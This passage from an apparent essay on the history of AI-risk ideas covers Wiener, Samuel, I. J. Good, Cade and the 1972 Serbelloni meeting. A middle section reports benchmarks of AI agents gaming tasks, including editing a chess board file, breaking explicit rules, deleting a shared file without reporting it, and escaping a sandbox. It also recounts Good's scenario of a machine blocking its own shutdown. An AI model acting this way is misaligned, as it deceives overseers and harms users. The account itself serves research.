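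Wiener also considered why people might fail to take precautions. He described "gadget worshipers", who admire machines partly because machines never talk back and partly because people can leave a terrible decision to a machine and feel that they are not to blame. He compared the second motive to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks. Samuel wanted people to remember that a machine's intentions are human intentions, and he and Wiener fully agreed about human responsibility.

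In a long technical passage on machines that reproduce themselves, Wiener explained how an engineer could feed the same random electrical noise into an unknown machine and an adjustable one, multiply their outputs and average the result over time. The averages give the settings at which the adjustable machine behaves like the unknown one. Small errors in copying would pass to later copies, so machines could in principle evolve by natural selection. He did not describe this as a danger or suggest that each generation would be more intelligent or arrive sooner than the last.

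### Samuel's later verdict

Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, when he commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had denied that the danger from machines lay in an independent will. Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and gave Wiener's 1960 article as his example. He told the editor of Wiener's collected works that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review while disagreeing with Wiener so much.

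In one draft, Samuel called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified" and the computer contribute so much to human progress. That was a fair description of computers in 1981. But Wiener had warned about machines that learn, act too fast for anyone to intervene, and take actions that nobody can undo. Few computers in 1981 did all three, so their good record did not test his argument.

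In the drafts, Samuel attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 to the crudeness of computers compared with brains, but reported that this gap had narrowed greatly, since engineers could soon expect to fit a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. He nevertheless wrote that Wiener's reassuring conclusion was "still valid", without giving it new support. In another passage he feared that Wiener's obsession would have greatly increased if Wiener had foreseen these developments. He meant this as a comment on Wiener's state of mind, but in making it he also conceded that better machines gave Wiener more to worry about.

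Samuel's deeper, moral complaint was that critics of automation did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener could have accepted most of that. In the bottle factory, the owner is at fault because he gave a bad instruction and did not check the result, but the computer makes his ordinary mistake much more damaging.

### Agents that game their tasks

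Researchers can now measure how often AI systems engage in reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The systems are usually agents, AI models that carry out tasks by taking many steps on a computer.

A 2025 experiment closely resembles Wiener's game-playing machine. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Wiener had warned in 1954 that a learning machine might stop playing chess if its designers failed to make the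 rules a constraint. The rules did not constrain the models in this experiment, because they could edit the board.

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of software files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Like the monkey's paw, the agent did what the user had asked but caused harm that the user had not thought to rule out.

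The rates differ enormously between models:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are rough because there are so few scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for these public tests itself.

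These results confirm Wiener's first premise, since agents do find ways to meet a target that the people who set it did not intend. They do not support the idea that the problem must get worse as machines improve. One of the most capable models in the world cheated least often, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce cheating, at least where a test can detect it.

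Stating the purpose more fully also helps, as Wiener would have expected, but only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of cases, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. When the researchers listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure, so some of it used routes that a rule against web searches did not cover.

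Incomplete instructions do not fully explain why machines pursue the wrong purpose, because AI models sometimes break explicit rules. In its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute did not prompt any model to cheat, and it counted an action as cheating only if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out. Unlike Wiener's bottle factory, which had no information about what its owner really wanted, this model had been given the relevant rule. A likely explanation is that training had rewarded it for passing tests, so people had in effect given it two purposes, one through training and one through instructions, and it sometimes followed the first at the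 expense of the second.

Samuel's account fits these systems less well than it fitted his own program. Nobody at OpenAI specified in advance that a model should break the rules of a test. His claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in can still be defended literally, because the behaviour can be traced to rewards that people chose. But the programmers did not intend the behaviour, and Wiener was worried about such unintended results.

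AI agents can be hard to correct even after someone notices a problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent did. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The reviewer had the information and acted in time, but its correction did not undo the effect of the example.

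None of these experiments shows machines taking control of anything, and the harm they record is mostly small. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved outside tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about failures than successes, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. The site classes 79 per cent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Only 6 per cent involve reward hacking.

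There has been at least one serious case. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for a person to have followed one by one. The agents were pursuing a score and looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

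The published rates may also be too low. AISI used an AI monitor to review what the models did, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. It warns that the consequences could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays the same, since more capable models could find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. In the bottle factory, that would mean a larger daily surplus and a longer wait before the owner looks.

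## Good and the intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1998

While Turing and Wiener wrote about machines that people design, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, wrote about machines that design other machines. He argued that such machines would improve very quickly, and over forty years he gave several different answers about what would then happen to humanity. An obvious objection to his argument is that a machine cannot build something better than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had examined this objection a decade earlier.

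### Von Neumann's threshold

Experience with factories suggests that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product as well as rules for doing the work. Each generation should therefore be simpler than the last. Yet living things reproduce, and they have become more complicated over the course of evolution.

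Von Neumann worked on this puzzle in lectures in 1948 and 1949. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of 20 September 1948, he imagined an automaton in a reservoir full of loose parts. It has a builder, which assembles whatever an instruction describes, a copier, which duplicates the instruction, and a controller. The controller has the builder make a new machine and the copier duplicate the instruction, then puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases the machine. If the instruction describes the whole automaton, the new machine is a replica that can also reproduce. If the instruction also describes some other device, the automaton builds that too. A chance error in that part of the instruction passes to the descendants without stopping them from reproducing.

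Von Neumann concluded that automata below a minimum level of complication can build only simpler automata, but that those above it can build equals or even "higher entities". He said in 1949 that above a "critical size" the process "can become explosive", in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate.

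Muehlhauser writes that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann's wording is similar, and he removed an objection to Good's argument before Good made it, but his mechanism is different. His automata become more capable through inherited errors, as organisms do, and none of them designs a better one. He did not predict how fast this would happen or describe it as a danger. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted complex automata that could solve pressing problems in science and engineering, and saw self-reproduction as a way to get them.

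### The lecture at IBM

Good first wrote about the subject in 1951, in his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Douglas Hartree was the physicist who had told *The Times* that computers do only what people instruct them to do. Good suggested, without mentioning an explosion, that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

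He did so on 17 December 1958, in a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in New York State. IBM issued the lecture the following June as a report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes. Good was not very impressed with the results so far. He listed choosing a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. But he liked the idea of partly random networks, and guessed that an efficient intelligent machine would combine them with an ordinary computer.

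Good also defined learning in a way that allows improvement at several levels. In his definition, an organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for achieving that aim. Its method of improving the procedure is itself a procedure, so it can improve that too, and so on. He added that a machine that could recognise when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so sometimes improve without doing anything in the outside world.

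Near the end of the paper, Good wrote that once people have a capable enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" will then clearly occur, he said. People will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody will need to work. The outcome could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He said the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

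Good went further than Turing and Wiener by naming human extinction as a possible result of building thinking machines, and he did so before Wiener's article in *Science*. His treatment is very short. He doesn't describe how machines would come to exterminate anyone, and he writes as if giving them the right aim were a matter of remembering to do it. But the trouble with Williamson's humanoids came from their aim of serving human beings.

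Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that there would then be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having a great many. He valued research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because he thought it would lengthen this transition and "give human beings a chance to adapt". He wanted people to start early with weaker machines, not to slow down, so that the strong ones would come as less of a shock.

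Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to build, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone built one in the next hundred years. Counting from 1959, that gives a range of about 1972 to 1989.

### A lizard, a baby and Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1962 in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited, Good described a route to the intelligence explosion. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" by spending a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

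The result would be an explosive development in science, by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". In a note he traced this claim to his IBM lecture and the 1951 review. Medicine would make great advances every month. The machines would also have to give political and economic advice, partly to deal with problems they had caused: overpopulation from curing disease, and unemployment from the robots they designed.

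All this depended on the machines being "properly 'motivated'". Some people objected that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. His missile example shows that a machine can pursue a target without having a will, a point Samuel had missed in his reply to Wiener.

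Good then noticed a problem with his own theory. A selfish machine might not design a much better one, because the new machine would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This works only if the machine regards the enlarged version as itself, which he did not discuss. He also did not consider what else a machine that objected to being replaced might do.

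He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. His tone is much more cheerful here than in the IBM lecture, and he does not mention extermination.

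### What the 1965 paper says

Good gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft of his best-known paper that April, according to the acknowledgements reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. The paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), is mostly about the brain. Good develops a theory that neurons work together in assemblies and subassemblies, and predicts that the first ultraintelligent machine will probably use vast artificial neural circuits. He declines to guess how later machines will work, since ultraintelligent machines will design them.

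In his famous passage, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any man, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

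Many quotations stop there and leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, ends the quotation before this condition and puts a full stop where Good had a comma. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, does the same, which is more surprising because the institute has every reason to quote a warning about control. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*.

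Good's condition makes the promise of endless inventions depend on a machine that already obeys well enough to give honest advice about making it obey. A machine could be docile at first and help people find safeguards for its successors, so the condition isn't quite circular. But people would need a way to tell whether the advice was honest, and Good does not offer one. He adds only that it is curious how seldom anyone makes the point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Stanley Kubrick later consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), whose spaceship computer, HAL 9000, turns on the crew.

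Readers also often leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." So in 1965 Good believed that the greater danger was failing to build the machine, or building it too late. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, includes both omitted parts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book about the risks of AI. He thinks Good had in mind problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. Good expected the machines to create social problems, but thought they might be able to solve these along with the ones "created by microbes and men".

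In the 1965 paper, Good urgently wanted an ultraintelligent machine built and also thought that controlling it was an open problem, so quoting the paper as a straightforward warning leaves out half of his view. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

### Returns to further design

Good's argument has more steps than its few sentences suggest:

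1. People can build a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same.
4. Each improvement makes the next one quicker or larger, so that progress accelerates.

The third step does not quite follow from the first two. A machine that is better than any one engineer may still be worse than the thousands of engineers who built it, drawing on decades of earlier work. Running many copies of the machine could make up the difference. The fourth step is weaker, because it depends on the returns to further design effort. A cleverer designer may make faster progress, but the remaining problems may also be harder. Good used the word "unquestionably" for a claim he had little evidence for.

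A simple model shows how much depends on it. The model is later than Good, who never put times on successive redesigns. Suppose that the first redesign takes *T* years, and that each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total time for any number of redesigns stays below

*T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + … = *T* ÷ (1 − *r*).

If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the redesigns take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and an endless series of them fits within four years. If each takes nine tenths as long as the last, the limit is 20 years. If each takes as long as the last, the total time has no limit. Ten redesigns take 20 years, a hundred take 200, and the machines improve at a steady pace, with no explosion. If each takes a tenth longer than the last, the first ten take about 32 years and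 progress slows down.

No real process could fit infinitely many redesigns into four years, since building and testing anything takes time. If a redesign takes at least a month, the halving stops after the fifth, nearly four years in, and each later redesign takes a month. The size of each improvement also matters. If the first redesign makes the machine 50 per cent better, the second 25 per cent, the third 12.5 per cent, and so on, the final machine is only about 2.4 times as good as the original, even if all the redesigns finish within four years.

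People would also slow the series if machines could do only most of the design work. Suppose a redesign takes people two years, and machines learn to do nine tenths of it instantly while people still do the rest at their old speed. Each redesign then takes about ten weeks, and redesigns get no faster until machines can do the remaining tenth as well. Good's definition rules this case out because his machine is better than people at every part of the work, but real machines might go through this stage first.

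Good did give some reason to expect high returns, at least around the human level. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains in the usual way. In the 1965 paper Good agreed that building one would be uneconomical, but thought that "at double the cost" the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. This is the same reasoning as in the step from the baby to the baby Newton. A genius does not need a brain many times larger than other people's, so a little more machinery might produce much more intelligence. Good also expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. These arguments support the idea that machines could get well past human ability, but leave open whether the returns stay high afterwards.

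In a note to the 1962 essay, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. He wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation and become "mentally unbalanced", much as companies and countries can grow too large. This might explain why people are not more intelligent. Good preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, a problem that would not limit a machine. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but if it did have one, he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses.

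An editor of the book added a note with a different objection. Some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them. His example was psychical research, but the objection applies equally to designing better machines. Yudkowsky later examined this question at length. He called it one of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and still described it as an open problem.

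### Why switching the machine off might not work

Good returned to the danger in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), published in an environmental journal. Much of the article is a survey. He sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and proposes a "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. But he also discusses turning off the power, a safeguard Turing had mentioned in passing.

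Good thought that switching the machine off would not be so simple, and explained why in passages that Muehlhauser reprints. The machine could recommend its own operators, advising that they be well paid and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

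Wiener had worried that people would not know in time that they needed the switch. In Good's scenario, people know they need it but can't reach it, because the machine has taken away their access. It does this mostly through advice that looks reasonable, such as hiring well-paid, experienced staff, which a sensible employer would do anyway. The machine no longer needs anyone's consent by the time it uses force.

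Good assumes that the machine wants to stay on but does not explain why it would. A machine with no such wish would have no reason to do this. The modern argument is that a machine has a reason to stay on because it cannot achieve most goals once somebody has switched it off. Good concluded that people should watch the machines' motives as closely as they ought to watch those of politicians.

Good argued that even if there was only a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He called for an association to consider the subject, and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and "the safeguards". Defenders of work on AI risk today use much the same argument, that a small probability of a very large harm justifies effort now.

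By 1970, Good had made five of the six claims that make up the modern concern. He came close to the sixth, about wrong goals, when he wrote about aims and motivation, but unlike Wiener, he never showed how a well-meant goal could misfire. He spread his claims over eleven years and several publications, so someone who read only one would have seen only part of the case.

Good's view of extinction was also unusual. If machines took over and people died out, he wrote, the machines' society would continue to be complex and interesting, but it would apparently be pointless because nobody would be there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, theirs would be a "zombie world". Good gave such a world a value of zero, and he thought many human societies had been worse, because most people in them had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

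In 1982 Good considered how to make a machine ethical. He observed that philosophers had worked on their problems for 2,500 years and were nowhere near solving them. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. As with his condition of 1965, people would be relying on the machine to help make itself safe. If they could not settle the ethics themselves, they would also find it hard to recognise a wrong answer.

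### From survival to extinction

The evidence for Good's last view is second-hand. Good worked in Blacksburg, Virginia, from 1967, and after his death in 2009 Barrat visited his friends there. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, remembered that he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and gave Barrat a short autobiography from Good's papers. Good had written it in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, but nobody read it out at the ceremony.

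As Barrat quotes it, Good wrote in the third person. He recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, said he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

Barrat was already convinced that an intelligence explosion would end badly, and he was clearly pleased to find Good on his side. His dates are also not always reliable. He writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea of the explosion emerged two years later, but Good had lectured at IBM on both in December 1958. Still, Barrat quotes the autobiography at some length, and Pendleton had mentioned Good's change of mind before Barrat saw the autobiography, so there is little reason to doubt that Good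 wrote the words.

It is less certain that they amount to the "U-turn" Barrat describes. Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959 and of extinction in 1970. He later thought extinction more likely, but he says only that he "suspects" it. His clearest reversal was about rivalry between countries. In 1962 he expected the American and Russian machines to make peace and perhaps bring about a world government. By 1998 he believed that such rivalry would keep people from stopping the machines.

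Good wrote this two years before Yudkowsky founded his institute, which matters for who raised the concern first. The date isn't evidence of influence, because the page stayed among Good's papers until Barrat asked about them.

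## AI researchers discuss takeover, 1960 to 1979

In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine. Nobody founded one, but in June 1972 ten men met in a villa on Lake Como to discuss the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity. Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, organised the meeting. He and Good had been close friends since they broke codes together in the Second World War. Researchers and journalists had already been arguing about such threats for more than a decade.

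### Fears about computers in the 1960s

Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines" in 1960. He wanted to improve the climate for research on artificial intelligence, so he examined why many people disliked the idea of intelligent machines. He proposed measuring intelligence by degree along many dimensions, so that a machine could surpass people on some but not others. Like Turing, he saw the hostility mainly as an obstacle to research.

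In *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in the business magazine *Fortune* in October, Burck (1964) identified the public's three main fears about computers. Computers might cause mass unemployment. They might become so intelligent that most people would have a humiliatingly inferior place in the world. And because computers give such neat answers, people might let them make moral and social decisions. Burck thought this last fear wouldn't matter if computers ever became more intelligent than people, because their judgments would then be better too. Wiener's bottle factory is a reason to doubt this, because it was very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

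Arthur Samuel told Burck that programs would one day instruct a machine to design and build a more powerful one. Good's intelligence explosion begins with the same step, but Samuel was not alarmed. He held that a machine could do this only after a person had shown it how, and that the person would need to understand more than the machine did. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

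Burck supported him by estimating that copying a brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That is nearly 100 million times too high by the article's own figures. Ten billion cells with about 100 connections each would cost $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections, less than half the cost of the Apollo programme.

Other researchers expected much more from computers. Marvin Minsky of MIT thought the coming era would "quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted a program that could do practically everything a human brain can. Burck presents all three as optimists. They accepted that machines might surpass people, but he quotes none of them calling this a threat.

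The psychologist Ulric Neisser was more worried. He said that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But he called the computer "shallowly motivated" because it pursues only the problem assigned to it, whereas people serve many motives at once, even when they think they are concentrating on one thing. He thought this did not matter in technical work, where success is fairly easy to define, but mattered a great deal in military, social or moral decisions.

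David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had made a similar argument in *Science*. Their example was a computer that plots the route of a new road from physical factors and ignores how ugly the result will be. They also worried that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to exercise any judgment. They wanted people to stay involved "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". Their argument is very close to Wiener's of 1960. Burck brought it to a large business readership, but replied that it rested on supposition rather than experience, and that smarter competitors would soon beat any company that let a computer do its thinking.

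*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) connects such worries with the spread of automation. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The critic Lewis Mumford wrote of a "megamachine", a combination of technology and bureaucracy that escapes the control of even the managers who run it. He admired the astronaut John Glenn for insisting on steering his spacecraft by hand when its automatic control began to fail. Like Wiener in his account of large organisations, Mumford described people losing control to a system made partly of other people, so his argument did not depend on a thinking machine. Popular magazines also discussed thinking machines. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), Arthur C. Clarke called the thinking machine the dream "most fraught with promise and peril".

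### Rival countries and machine government

Burck expected competition to stop companies from handing too much over to computers. In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade argued that competition between countries would have the opposite effect. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reprints the passage from his book.

Cade wrote that building a machine with superhuman thinking ability would take a major national effort. A government that had paid for one would want full use of it, so it would consult the machine on major policy questions. The government would then face an "awful dilemma", because the machine could not make good decisions if information was withheld from it, but withholding nothing would virtually surrender control of the country to the machine. Even so, someone would eventually build one, because any major nation led by such a machine would quickly dominate the others. Other countries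 would then have to accept "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that already had them. Cade expected this to end in a single dictatorship over the Earth.

The dilemma is weaker than Cade thought, because a government can tell an adviser everything and still reject the advice. His point about rivalry is stronger, because if the machine has better judgment, a government that keeps overruling it will lose ground to one that does not. Each government might therefore hand over power for reasons that make sense at the time, even if the machine does not want power. Good came to a similar view of international competition by 1998.

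D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* appeared in the same year as Cade's book. According to *Dark Side of All-Powerful AI Predicted in 1966 Science Fiction Novel* (Savino, 2023), a scientist named Charles Forbin builds the supercomputer Colossus to protect the United States from foreign enemies. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two machines join forces and use nuclear missiles to make people obey them. Good had expected such a merger to be peaceful. Muehlhauser writes that Cade "argued the same thing" as the novel, but the novel tells a story rather than making an argument, and its machines take power by force, while Cade's receive it from governments.

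Muehlhauser's timeline also includes Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), about a program that learns to break into other computers and finds ways to make itself more intelligent. It tries to survive and gather resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser describes these ideas in terms that Bostrom introduced decades later, but the ideas themselves are in the novel.

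### The Serbelloni conference

In August 1970 Michie began corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation about a conference on the risks of his field. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, uses the foundation's archive and Michie's papers to reconstruct what followed. The foundation paid for the meeting and held it at its conference centre, the Villa Serbelloni, from 11 to 15 June 1972.

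Michie first planned to call the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". In April 1971 he described its subject to the foundation entirely in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers. By the time the group met, the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell considers the change significant because "responsibility" raises the question of what researchers ought to do, whereas "implications" can be good or bad and impose no particular duty on researchers.

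The reading Michie chose included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine and a 1972 article on the effects of computers on society by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. Two other papers were technical and did not mention society. Michie included nothing by Wiener, whose earlier warning was the best known. Good's argument reached the AI researchers of 1972 through his friendship with Michie.

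Michie had written little on the subject himself and relied on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found Michie's department. Gregory warned that important effects of a technology can have unnoticed causes. For example, horse-drawn buses had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and residents fell ill. He also argued that measuring the results of a machine judge could not settle whether to use one, because the question was moral. The foundation's advisers liked the paper, but Gregory had moved to Bristol and did not attend.

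Besides Michie, the group consisted of John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour, the only one without a background in the field, attended as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, also came. Michie insisted that she was a full member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the wives, and Green's outline of the meeting does not mention her. Olson thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers".

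McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, moved to Stanford in 1962 and was still there in 1972, though Powell places him at MIT. The error does not affect her argument that the group came from a few elite institutions. She also corrects the philosopher Margaret Boden, who wrote that McCarthy refused to attend because it was too early to speculate. Powell cites a Rockefeller Foundation document that lists him as an expert speaker. The document also contains Michie's biographies of the participants, so it may have been written beforehand, which would make it better evidence of who was expected than of who came.

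In April 1972 McCarthy told Michie that the meeting might just waste their time, and outlined what he would argue there. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but this might take five years or five hundred because the fundamental discoveries had not yet been made. He did not expect people and machines to live as equals, because the next generation of computers would make a machine of human intelligence far more intelligent. He also thought robots were unlikely to want freedom or power, since somebody would have to go to the trouble of programming human motives into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have machines advise people on how to reach their goals within set limits.

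McCarthy saw a danger in systems that improve themselves in ways people do not understand. He warned that if a programmer built a machine to get its designer to press a reward button, the machine might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. Turing never gave his machine with pleasure and pain keys a motive for taking control, but McCarthy's example includes one. The example also undermines McCarthy's own reassurance, because the machine has no human wish for freedom or power and seeks control only to get its reward.

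McCarthy considered efforts of this kind at the time too primitive to be dangerous. Powell does not discuss the warning. She emphasises his confidence that AI would solve the problem of how to use AI, quoting his prediction that people would "understand the consequences of alternate policies much better" with its help. He suggested waiting until such a system existed and then asking it. This has the same weakness as Good's plan to ask a docile machine how to control it.

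Green's outline of the discussion lists the risks that the group identified:

- loss of freedom as people transfer decisions to machines
- loss of control because people cannot understand complex systems
- computer networks that run cities with no regard for human values
- "aids for political megalomaniacs"
- democratic tyranny, through better ways of detecting, persuading and coercing people
- "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence"

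Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explained how the loss of control might happen. Ordinary computing would gradually link the systems that run a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. Research on robots for space and the oceans would then, as a by-product, give these networks the ability to plan and make decisions. Residents would come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This passive loss of control resembles the danger in *The Machine Stops*, but in 1972 practising researchers were forecasting it.

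The group's proposed remedies included state control of access to large databases, to hinder the megalomaniacs. Michie also recommended auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. Most of these remedies were technical and required more research in the group's own field. The outline gave benefits, including computer aids for artists and a major contribution to science, about as much space as risks. It listed the possible merging of people and computers into "mixed societies" as controversial because members could not agree whether it was good or bad.

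All the participants signed a conclusion for the foundation. In it, they acknowledged that developments in computing had increasingly important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. They did not call for any action.

Michie tried to continue the work by asking for £4,000 for a two-year study by the same group, although Balfour told him there "seemed rather little support" for it among the members. He then tried to arrange a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. He invited an Oxford historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams to broaden the discussion. In 1977 he raised the subject at a conference in Leningrad. He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh on the philosophy, social implications and practice of machine intelligence.

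### Michie's poll

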